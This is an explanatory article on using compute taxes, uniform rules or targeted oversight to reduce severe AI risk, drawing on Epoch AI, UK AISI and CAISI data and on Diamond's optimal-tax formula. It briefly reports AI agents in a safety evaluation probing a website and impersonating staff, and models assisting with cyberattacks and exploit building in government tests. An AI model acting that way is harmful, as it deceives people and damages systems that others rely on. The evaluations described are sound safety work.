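# Compute taxes, uniform rules and targeted oversight of AI developers

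## What are compute levies, uniform rules and targeted oversight?

Compute levies, uniform regulation and targeted oversight are three ways for a government to reduce the risk of severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Such harm could come from a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon or a system that its developer can no longer control. A compute levy is any charge on computing power, whether the law calls it a tax or a fee. Most levies proposed so far are meant to raise revenue rather than to reduce this risk. Uniform regulation puts the same duties on every company that develops AI, whatever its size or the risk it creates. Under targeted oversight, a regulator requires audits, testing, reports or prior approval only for the developers it judges to carry most of the risk.

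### Compute, and why regulators look to it

"Compute" is the industry term for computing power. Developers use it first for training, in which a model learns from data by adjusting its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. They then use it for inference, which is running the trained model to answer users or carry out tasks.

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOPS, with a capital S, means floating-point operations per second and measures hardware speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes the two because a limit in FLOP applies to a training run, while a limit in FLOPS applies to a cluster of machines.

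For language models, the usual estimate is C = 6PD, where C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), however, reports that its training runs used about 8.32PD, almost 40 percent more than the formula gives, largely because the software repeated some calculations to save memory. A tax law would have to specify which figure to tax.

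*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for governing AI through its hardware. Training frontier models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of power, so it is hard to hide. A chip's owner can refuse others access to it, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Inspectors can also count chips and check their published specifications, but there is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent.

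The chip supply chain and the ownership of finished chips are also concentrated, so a tax office would have few companies to deal with. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

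A levy on compute would noticeably raise the cost of developing frontier models. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI attributed 47 to 67 percent of that cost to hardware, 29 to 49 percent to research staff and the small remainder to energy. At those shares, a 10 percent rise in hardware prices would add roughly 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a model.

Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify. That is a fair description of hardware capacity, but it is harder to prove what the hardware has computed. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical way to check them. A levy on training compute would be based on the same self-reported figures and would give developers a new reason to understate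 them.

### Externalities, marginal harm and price response

The economic argument for charging developers starts with externalities, which are costs that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it and are not compensated. Factory smoke is the textbook example. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, extend the idea to catastrophic AI risk: the developer keeps the profit from building a more powerful model, while everyone, including later generations, bears the small risk of disaster. The developer's decisions about how far to scale up and when to release do not reflect that cost to others.

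In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou argued for using taxes to correct market failures. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. If one more hour of a factory's work does $2 of damage to its neighbours, the tax is $2 an hour, and the owner stops running the factory in hours when his profit before the tax is less than $2.

For AI, the corresponding quantity is marginal harm, the expected harm to others from one more unit of compute used by a given developer. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra 10²⁴ FLOP raises a developer's chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster by one in a hundred million. The marginal harm, and therefore the Pigouvian tax, is then $10,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody can observe that probability, and Faivre and Cen call estimates of catastrophic harm inherently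 speculative. Marginal harm also depends on the developer, because a careless company and a careful one can impose very different risks with the same amount of compute.

Some economists doubt that the correct tax is positive. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), an essay in the economics newsletter Economic Forces, accepts Pigou's rule but points to benefits that compute users create for others, such as cheaper chips and inventions in other industries. If those benefits exceed the harms, the rule implies a subsidy. This objection is strongest against a charge on all computing and weaker against a charge on a developer whose next model carries a real chance of catastrophe, because the harm in that case may be very large.

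What a charge achieves also depends on the price response, meaning how much a developer cuts its compute when the price rises. As a ratio of percentages it is the price elasticity:

elasticity = percentage cut in use ÷ percentage rise in price

If a 10 percent price rise cuts use by 2 percent, the elasticity is 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. (Economists often write it with a minus sign, since use falls as price rises.) At an elasticity of 1, the same price rise would cut use by 10 percent.

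### Kinds of levy

A compute levy can be a tax or a fee, depending on what the payer gets for the money. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that sets many tax standards, defines taxes as "compulsory, unrequited payments", meaning the government owes the payer no particular service in return. A compute tax fits this definition whether it is meant to raise general revenue or reduce compute use. A compute fee pays for a service or for supervision, and the authority usually sets it to recover the cost. American tobacco companies, for example, pay user fees that help fund their regulation by the Food and Drug Administration.

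A Pigouvian tax should be set as high as the marginal harm, while a fee only has to cover a budget, and the budgets are small. Faivre and Cen report that Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in the 2026 fiscal year. OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Collecting the center's full $10 million from OpenAI would have added 0.2 percent to that bill. Such a fee could pay for inspectors, but it would hardly change how much compute OpenAI used.

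Korinek and Lockwood (2026), economists who study public finance under advanced AI, distinguish taxes on owning computing hardware from taxes on its use or output. A company owes an annual charge per chip even when the chip is idle. This discourages buying chips, but another hour of training on a chip the company already owns adds no tax. A charge per FLOP or per chip-hour rises with every run, which is closer to what Pigou's rule requires, but someone has to meter the use.

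A third possibility is a sales tax on data-centre time. Faivre and Cen think its main weakness is vertical integration, because a large company can build its own data centre and buy no time from anyone. Extending the tax to internal use would close that gap, but the tax would have to be a fixed sum per unit, since internal use has no sale price to take a percentage of. Some of the biggest users are already vertically integrated. Epoch AI finds that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks to chips it designs itself.

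Any of these charges needs a legal definition of taxable compute, and Economic Forces doubts that a workable one exists. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to count a graphics chip that renders a video game or a phone that corrects spelling. Companies could avoid a narrow definition by relabeling their machines, while a broad one would tax everything with a processor. Restricting the levy to large clusters of AI chips would exclude phones and gaming hardware but still cover many companies that build no frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, with most of it in use outside the frontier developers. A flat rate per unit of compute would therefore collect most of its money from companies that don't build the most capable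 models.

The remaining choice is whether to tax training or inference. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a surcharge on inference at the point of sale. A 10 percent tax would add 10 cents to $1 of tokens. Their proposal aims to protect public revenue and living standards as machines replace workers, and it would exempt sales between businesses to avoid discouraging investment in AI. The design makes sense for that aim, but it does little about severe risk because, as Faivre and Cen observe, a token tax does not cover the training that produces the models.

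Sastry and colleagues give reasons to act at the training stage. Once a model is trained, thieves can steal it or its developer can publish it, and a copy can then run on relatively little hardware, which authorities would struggle to find. A model can also be dangerous inside the company that made it, before any customer uses it.

But a charge on training alone would also miss a lot of compute. Of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on training and research in 2024, only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models, according to Epoch AI. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, so a levy on final runs would have covered only a tenth of the total. Developers can also shift work from training to inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model improves when it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem, and suggests that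 a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. Moving an activity to a place or form that a tax or rule does not reach is called leakage. Charging for inference as well would reduce leakage, but would also tax a great deal of harmless use.

### Less compute, or less harm from each unit

The expected harm from an AI developer is *h* × *q*, where *q* is the amount of compute the developer uses and *h* is the average harm expected from each unit. A levy mainly affects *q*, while rules and audits mainly affect *h*.

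Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer uses 100 units of compute and each carries $10 of expected harm, for a total of $1,000. If a levy raises the price of compute by 10 percent and the price elasticity is 0.2, the developer cuts back to 98 units and expected harm falls to $980. Suppose instead that an auditor finds weak protection against theft of the model, and the repair lowers the expected harm per unit by 30 percent. The developer still uses 100 units, but expected harm falls to $700. If the audit finds nothing, or the developer ignores it, the total stays at $1,000. When compute use responds weakly to price, a levy reduces expected harm only slightly, however accurately the tax office measures compute.

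Faivre and Cen also worry that a company may treat any tax on harmful conduct as a cost of doing business and carry on as before. That can be acceptable for ordinary pollution, since the money can compensate the victims or pay for the clean-up. But after irreversible harm, there may be nobody to compensate and nothing to repair.

A policy aimed at *q* can also affect *h*, and vice versa. Safety tests also run on chips, so unless the law exempts them, a levy on all compute makes them more expensive and could raise *h*. Complying with rules costs money that developers might otherwise have spent on chips, which lowers *q* a little. A fee that pays for inspectors affects *h* through their work, even if the fee is too low to discourage any training.

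Uniform regulation and targeted oversight both act on *h*, but they differ in which developers' *h* they act on. A uniform rule might require every developer to test its models for dangerous abilities before release, while a targeted regime might send inspectors to only four companies. Many laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which duties begin. In the terms used here, that is a form of targeting, and its accuracy depends on how closely training compute tracks danger.

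### Two facts that decide the comparison

The choice between a uniform policy and targeted oversight depends largely on how much marginal harm differs among developers. If a unit of compute were about equally dangerous whoever used it, a single tax rate could be right for all developers, and there would be little reason to inspect some companies and not others. If one developer's marginal harm is a hundred times another's, any flat rate is too low for the first, too high for the second, or both. Faivre and Cen make the same point about water. A gallon drawn in a drought-stricken region does more damage than one drawn where water is plentiful, so a uniform tax misprices at least one of them. Larger differences in marginal harm strengthen the case for targeted oversight, provided the regulator can tell which developers are dangerous.

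A levy's effect on risk also depends on how the most dangerous developers respond to price, which an average elasticity for the whole industry does not show. Suppose a 10 percent price rise leads small and relatively harmless developers to cut their compute by 10 percent, while a frontier developer with rich investors and a close rival cuts its own by 1 percent. Total compute falls, but most of the danger remains. If the two responses were reversed, the same levy would remove a good deal of risk. The effectiveness of an audit of the frontier developer does not depend on that developer's elasticity, but it does depend on the auditor's skill and on some power to make the company act on the findings.

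## Is AI risk concentrated in a few developers, and does training compute track it?

Targeted oversight makes sense only if a few developers account for most of the danger. Compute, capability and expected harm can each be concentrated without the others, so each needs its own evidence. Figures on chips are the easiest to find, but a cloud company can own a million chips and train nothing dangerous, and the developer of the most capable model may also guard it best.

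### Who holds the compute

Ownership of AI chips is well documented. Epoch AI used a dataset of chip purchases to estimate that five companies own 71 percent. But ownership is a poor guide to who develops frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. Google and Meta own very large fleets, but their frontier teams share them with Google's cloud customers and with the software that selects advertisements and posts.

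Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the chips. The unit is again the equivalent of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
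| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates add up to about 6.1 million. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but new chips take time to install, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly 12 to 16 million were operating. By these estimates, the five developers used 38 to 51 percent of the world's working AI compute. Likely users of the rest include smaller language-model companies, people running open models, recommender systems, and researchers in biology and robotics.

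Some of those other users could train large models too. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with one million H100 equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once, so a company with a small fraction of that hardware could do one. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold in European law.

The leaders' share seems to be growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and keep growing at those relative rates hold about 80 percent within five years. This isn't a forecast, since chip factories may not keep up. More recent figures also suggest that the leaders' share is growing. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third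 quarter of 2026. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

### How many developers have passed the thresholds

The best-known compute thresholds are 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025.

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Twelve developers made them, but OpenAI (eight models), Google (six) and Anthropic (five) made more than half. The others include Mistral in France, Huawei and ByteDance in China, and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Another 22 models may belong on the list, but Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute are too uncertain to tell.

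Only two models on the list have estimates above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10²⁶). Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative because the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI has since put the largest known run, for Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Outsiders will find it hard to check those numbers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the most capable systems are also the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, both of which are needed to estimate training compute with the formula C = 6PD.

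### Who builds the most capable models

The best evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from cybersecurity, because two governments regularly test AI models' cyber capabilities. Their results separate closed-weight from open-weight models. A closed-weight model stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it only through an interface. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run the model privately and modify it.

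The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tracked AI models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the most capable models have consistently been closed-weight. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an idea of the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

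One of the tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. Another test starts from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and the model has to turn each flaw into a working attack. The leading models achieved the most serious result, running any code they chose on the target, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

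Very few companies make models at that level. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the same browser test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 21 percent and was probably the best open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Using broader measures, Stanford HAI also finds frontier systems increasingly concentrated in a few organisations.

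But open-weight models follow within months. On short hacking tasks, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with closed models released four months before it. On longer simulated attacks, the gap was nearly seven months. For most of 2025, UK AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. In separate tests, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking in general. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 for overall capability, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026.

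The measured gap between models depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91 percent and Mythos Preview at 93. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 42 and 80. The private result is probably the better guide to the difference in capability, because public tests can hide differences once every strong model scores near the top, and their questions can leak into training data.

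UK AISI also warns that its four-to-seven-month figure may not apply to the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3 has since closed part of that gap. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the commercial testing company Irregular, describes a similar sequence on another set of hacking tasks. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025, closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3 followed some months later.

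There is strong evidence that capability is concentrated in a few developers in any given month, but only weak evidence that a particular capability stays concentrated over a year or two. A regulator that supervises two or three companies will probably see a new hacking ability before anyone else does. It may then have only about six months before the public can download a model with the same ability.

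### Whether expected harm follows capability

Expected harm is the hardest of the three to estimate. The case for concentration is that, in recent years, new dangers have first appeared inside a few companies. The most capable models could also presumably do the most damage if they escaped their developers' control.

The developer of a closed model can limit misuse by watching for abuse, banning users, improving its safeguards or withdrawing the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes those options. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building software exploits. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests. Users who run an open-weight model on their own machines can bypass whatever safeguards it has.

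Monitoring can reverse the ranking, so that a much stronger closed model enables fewer successful attacks than a weaker open one. In The Last Ones, a leading closed model succeeds in six of ten attempts and Kimi K3, an open model, in one of ten. If criminals made 1,000 attempts with each at those rates, and the closed developer's monitoring blocked 95 percent (an invented figure), 50 attempts would get through and 30 would succeed. Nobody blocks attempts with the open model, so 100 would succeed. The totals would be equal if monitoring blocked five attempts in six. These totals are useful only for comparing the two models, because real networks have defenders and the simulated one does not.

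Low prices add to the problem. UK AISI calculates that one full-length attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an update to GLM-5.2, produced working attacks on six Firefox browser releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

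Such examples undermine the case for concentration if last year's abilities are enough to cause a catastrophe. Much of the risk then already comes from people who download models, and inspecting Anthropic or OpenAI won't reach them. If a catastrophe requires abilities that only the two or three leading models have, most of the expected harm comes from their developers, at least until others catch up. We can't tell from the test results which is true, because they measure success on tasks, not damage in the world.

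Other companies can also cause problems using a frontier developer's product. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in October 2026, agents in a safety evaluation by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data.

Biology may be an exception to this pattern. A model trained on genetic or protein sequences has a narrow use and needs much less compute than a general language model. Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10²⁵ FLOP and found none. The revoked US executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The lower threshold was a precaution rather than a measurement of danger, but it reflects a reasonable worry that a small laboratory could build a hazardous tool while staying far below the compute thresholds for frontier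 developers.

The evidence that AI risk is concentrated in a few developers is strongest for loss of control and newly discovered abilities. For misuse of abilities that open models already have, the evidence mostly suggests that risk is not concentrated.

### How well training compute predicts capability

Two papers from 2024 set out the main positions on training compute as a measure of risk. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler called it the most suitable measure available for deciding which models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and a regulator can know it early and check it from outside. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, and that the thresholds then in use would probably fail to reduce risk.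 The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Heim and Koessler also thought that compute alone should not determine what a developer has to do.

The optimistic view drew on scaling laws. Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as developers add compute and data during pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a huge body of text. Lower prediction error correlates reasonably well with better performance on useful tasks. Regulators could therefore watch the companies buying the most chips and guess roughly what their next models could do.

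Epoch AI's list of large models provides a rough test of how closely training compute tracks benchmark scores. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. To check the method, its researchers repeatedly left out a model whose compute they knew and estimated that compute using the other models. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. DeepSeek-V2, for example, was trained with 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP but scored like a model trained with 4.6 × 10²⁴.

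An error of that size matters a great deal when two models fall on either side of a legal threshold, but hardly at all when one has a hundred times the compute of the other. The check also makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is, because Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because that extra computation may change how their scores relate to training compute.

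Reasoning models are one of several reasons why training compute has become a weaker proxy since 2024. Developers now put much more effort into post-training, which follows pretraining and includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for successful answers). Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this is why OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than the older and less capable GPT-4.5. More recently, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

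Post-training uses compute, and a law can count it. Caputo points out that the EU's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, but he doubts that this wording covers what makes reasoning models capable. Counting becomes even harder if a second company downloads an open model and trains it further, because neither company's own compute use would equal the total.

Distillation can also make a model's training compute understate the compute behind its abilities. A developer that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's models, but the accusation is unproven. If it is right, Kimi K3 benefited from more compute than Moonshot used to train it, and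 how far open-weight models lag behind the leading ones depends partly on how fast the leading companies move.

Even a count of operations can be misleading when inference matters more than training, because running an AI agent depends heavily on a chip's memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A charge per FLOP would have tracked only the growth in raw compute.

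Caputo expected these changes to spread frontier development among more companies. So far that has not happened to any great extent, judging by Stanford HAI's finding on concentration and by the government cyber tests. Large amounts of compute still seem to be necessary for a place among the leaders. Within that small group, compute is a poor guide to rank. The two largest training runs with published estimates were both xAI's, yet Anthropic and OpenAI made the top-scoring models in CAISI's comparison. (Their own largest runs may be bigger than anyone outside knows.)

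### What falling compute requirements do to a fixed number

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls threefold every year, then after *t* years it is

C(t) = C(0) ÷ 3ᵗ

Suppose some dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The table shows the compute it requires over four years and the tax on that compute at the previous section's invented rate of $10,000 per 10²⁴ FLOP.

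| Years from today | Training compute needed (FLOP) | Tax on the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $333,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $111,000 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $37,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $12,000 |

A threshold of 10²⁶ stops covering models with the capability almost immediately, and a threshold of 10²⁵ stops covering them after just over two years. A levy on compute continues to apply, but by the fourth year it has shrunk to 1/81 of its original size for a model that can do the same things.

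A threefold fall each year is a middling guess. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year. The paper's 95 percent interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months. At 14 months, the capability in the table would still need about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after four years, but at 5 months it would need only about 1.3 × 10²³. A legislator who sets a threshold today can't know whether it will stop covering the capability in 17 months or in nearly four years.

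The tax on a given capability shrinks as training it takes less compute, which may be appropriate because the harm can shrink too. For example, an attack that works this year may fail once companies have patched their software. If the harm from a capability falls as fast as the compute it needs, a constant tax per FLOP remains about right. But harm may fall much more slowly where defences take years to build, and cheaper training also puts the capability within reach of more people.

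The largest training runs keep growing, by four to five times a year according to Epoch AI, although data on closed models have been sparse since early 2025. This growth creates the opposite problem for a fixed threshold, which starts to cover models far behind the frontier. In Epoch AI's middle projection, 235 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030, but only about 11 of that year's models use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run. A rule that applied to only two or three companies in 2025 would by then apply to much of the industry.

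In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to plan for changing both the numbers and the measures. Whether to raise or lower a threshold depends on its purpose. To keep watching the leading developers, a government has to raise the threshold every year or define it as a share of the largest known run. To keep watching a particular dangerous capability, it has to lower the threshold, which quickly increases the number of models covered. In May 2025, Epoch AI already knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP.

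## What does a flat tax achieve when developers differ in risk and in response to price?

When developers differ in marginal harm, no flat rate is right for all of them, but one rate is better than the rest. In 1973, the economist Peter Diamond showed how to find the best flat charge for a congested facility, such as a road, whose users get in each other's way to different degrees. That charge is an average of the users' marginal harms, weighted towards those who respond most to the price. A flat tax on compute therefore works well if the dangerous developers are also the ones who cut back, and badly if they aren't.

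### Finding the best flat rate

Suppose developer *i* uses *aᵢ* units of compute when there is no tax, and uses *bᵢ* fewer units for every dollar of tax per unit. At a tax of *t* it uses

xᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢt

Each unit causes expected harm *hᵢ* to other people. For now, assume *hᵢ* is constant, so the developer's hundredth unit is as dangerous as its first.

Under a Pigouvian tax of its own *hᵢ*, each developer would stop at the unit that is worth exactly *hᵢ* to it after paying for the chips. A flat rate misses that point for every developer whose *hᵢ* differs from *t*. If the rate is too low by *hᵢ − t*, the developer uses *bᵢ(hᵢ − t)* units too many. The last of these does net damage of *hᵢ − t*, the first does almost none, and the average is half the largest. The number of units times the average damage gives a loss of ½*bᵢ*(*t − hᵢ*)². The same expression holds when the rate is too high, except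 that the loss then consists of useful computing that never happens. Over all developers, the loss is

L(t) = ½ Σ bᵢ(t − hᵢ)²

Economists call this a deadweight loss. A small increase in *t* changes it at the rate Σ*bᵢ*(*t − hᵢ*), which is zero at the best flat rate. Solving for *t* gives

t* = Σ bᵢhᵢ ÷ Σ bᵢ

In *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, Diamond (1973) states that the surcharge should be an average of the harms buyers cause, weighted by how strongly each buyer responds to price. A developer that would buy the same amount of compute at any price has a weight of zero, however dangerous it is, because a tax would not change how much it buys. A harmless developer that responds strongly brings the rate closer to zero, because overcharging it prevents a lot of useful computing.

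The weights reflect cuts in units of compute rather than percentages. A developer's *b* is its elasticity times its compute use, divided by the price, so a very large developer can have a large weight even if it reduces its use by only a small percentage.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a frontier developer uses 100 units of compute before any tax, with *h* = 10 and *b* = 1. Small developers together use another 100 units, with *h* = 0 and *b* = 9. The equal split is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the five leading developers' share of working compute. The other numbers are invented, and real price responses may differ considerably. If a unit costs $10 before tax, these values of *b* correspond to elasticities of 0.1 for the frontier developer and 0.9 for the small ones.

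The best flat rate is (1 × 10 + 9 × 0) ÷ (1 + 9) = $1.

| Charge per unit | Frontier developer's use | Small developers' use | Expected harm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | $1,000 | $50 |
| $1 for everyone | 99 | 91 | $990 | $45 |
| $5 for everyone | 95 | 55 | $950 | $125 |
| $10 for everyone | 90 | 10 | $900 | $450 |
| $10 for the frontier developer only | 90 | 100 | $900 | $0 |

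At a flat rate of $1, the frontier developer gives up one unit and the small developers, who pose no danger, give up nine. The loss falls by only a tenth. A flat rate of $10 would be exactly right for the frontier developer, but it would cut the small developers' computing by 90 percent and leave a loss nine times as large as with no tax. A rate of $5, the average harm per unit across all 200 units, is also worse than no tax. A charge of $10 on the frontier developer alone removes the whole loss.

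Expected harm falls much less than the loss does. The ideal charge still leaves $900 of the original $1,000 in expected harm, because each of the remaining 90 units is worth more to the developer than the $10 of harm it does. A government that finds $900 unacceptable must either believe that each unit does more than $10 of harm or look for a way to make each unit safer.

If the two price responses are swapped, so that the frontier developer has *b* = 9 and the small developers have *b* = 1, the loss without a tax is $450, because a developer that responds strongly to price uses many units that it values at less than the harm they do. The best flat rate rises to $9. The frontier developer cuts its use from 100 units to 19, expected harm falls from $1,000 to $190, and the loss falls by 90 percent to $45. The developers are as dangerous as before, and the flat tax does better only because the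 frontier developer, which poses the greater risk, now responds more strongly to price.

### How much of the loss a flat rate can remove

With no tax, the loss is ½Σ*bᵢhᵢ*². Putting *t** into the formula for *L* and comparing the two gives the share of the attainable gain that the best flat rate achieves:

share = (Σ bᵢhᵢ)² ÷ (Σ bᵢ × Σ bᵢhᵢ²)

In the first version of the example, the share is 10² ÷ (10 × 100), or 10 percent. In the second, it is 90² ÷ (10 × 900), or 90 percent. The share reaches 100 percent only if every developer that responds to the price has the same marginal harm. For example, if the small developers did not respond, a flat rate of $10 would be ideal, because it would cost them money without reducing their computing.

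The formula becomes simpler when some developers are equally dangerous and the rest are harmless. The share is then the dangerous developers' *b* divided by everyone's *b*, which is the fraction of the total cut in compute that comes from the dangerous developers. If they use 45 percent of all compute and respond to price as everyone else does, the best flat tax removes 45 percent of the loss. If their elasticity is 0.2 and everyone else's is 0.8, it removes about 17 percent.

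These are upper limits because they assume that the government picks the best rate, which requires knowing every developer's price response and marginal harm. They also assume that the dangerous developers are all equally dangerous, and differences among them reduce the share further.

### Letting the rate follow something observable

A government could also let the rate rise with something it can observe, such as a developer's training compute. In *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2020) worked out how much such a tax gains. They plot each payer's true marginal harm against the observable measure and fit a straight line. The best tax follows that line. How well this tax works depends on the fit's R², which runs from 0, when the measure explains none of the variation in harm, to 1, when it explains all of it.

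An R² of 0.3 means that the tax achieves 30 percent of the gain from replacing a flat tax set at average harm with individual rates. If the best flat rate on compute removes 10 percent of the loss, and training compute explains 30 percent of the remaining differences in harm, a tax that rises with training compute would remove 37 percent of the loss. That is the flat tax's 10 percent plus 30 percent of the remaining 90.

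The result holds when harm per unit is constant, payers respond linearly to price, and the errors in the tax are unrelated to how payers respond. If the last condition fails, Jacobsen and colleagues weight each payer in the fit by its price response, as Diamond did.

In the 2018 working-paper version, they applied the method to cars. American fuel-economy rules in effect tax a car model according to the fuel it burns per mile. The rules don't account for how many miles people drive it before scrapping it, which also determines its lifetime carbon emissions. Across car models, the official rating explained only 29 percent of the variation in those emissions. The authors concluded that such rules capture about a quarter to a third of the gain from a policy that also takes a car's lifespan into account.

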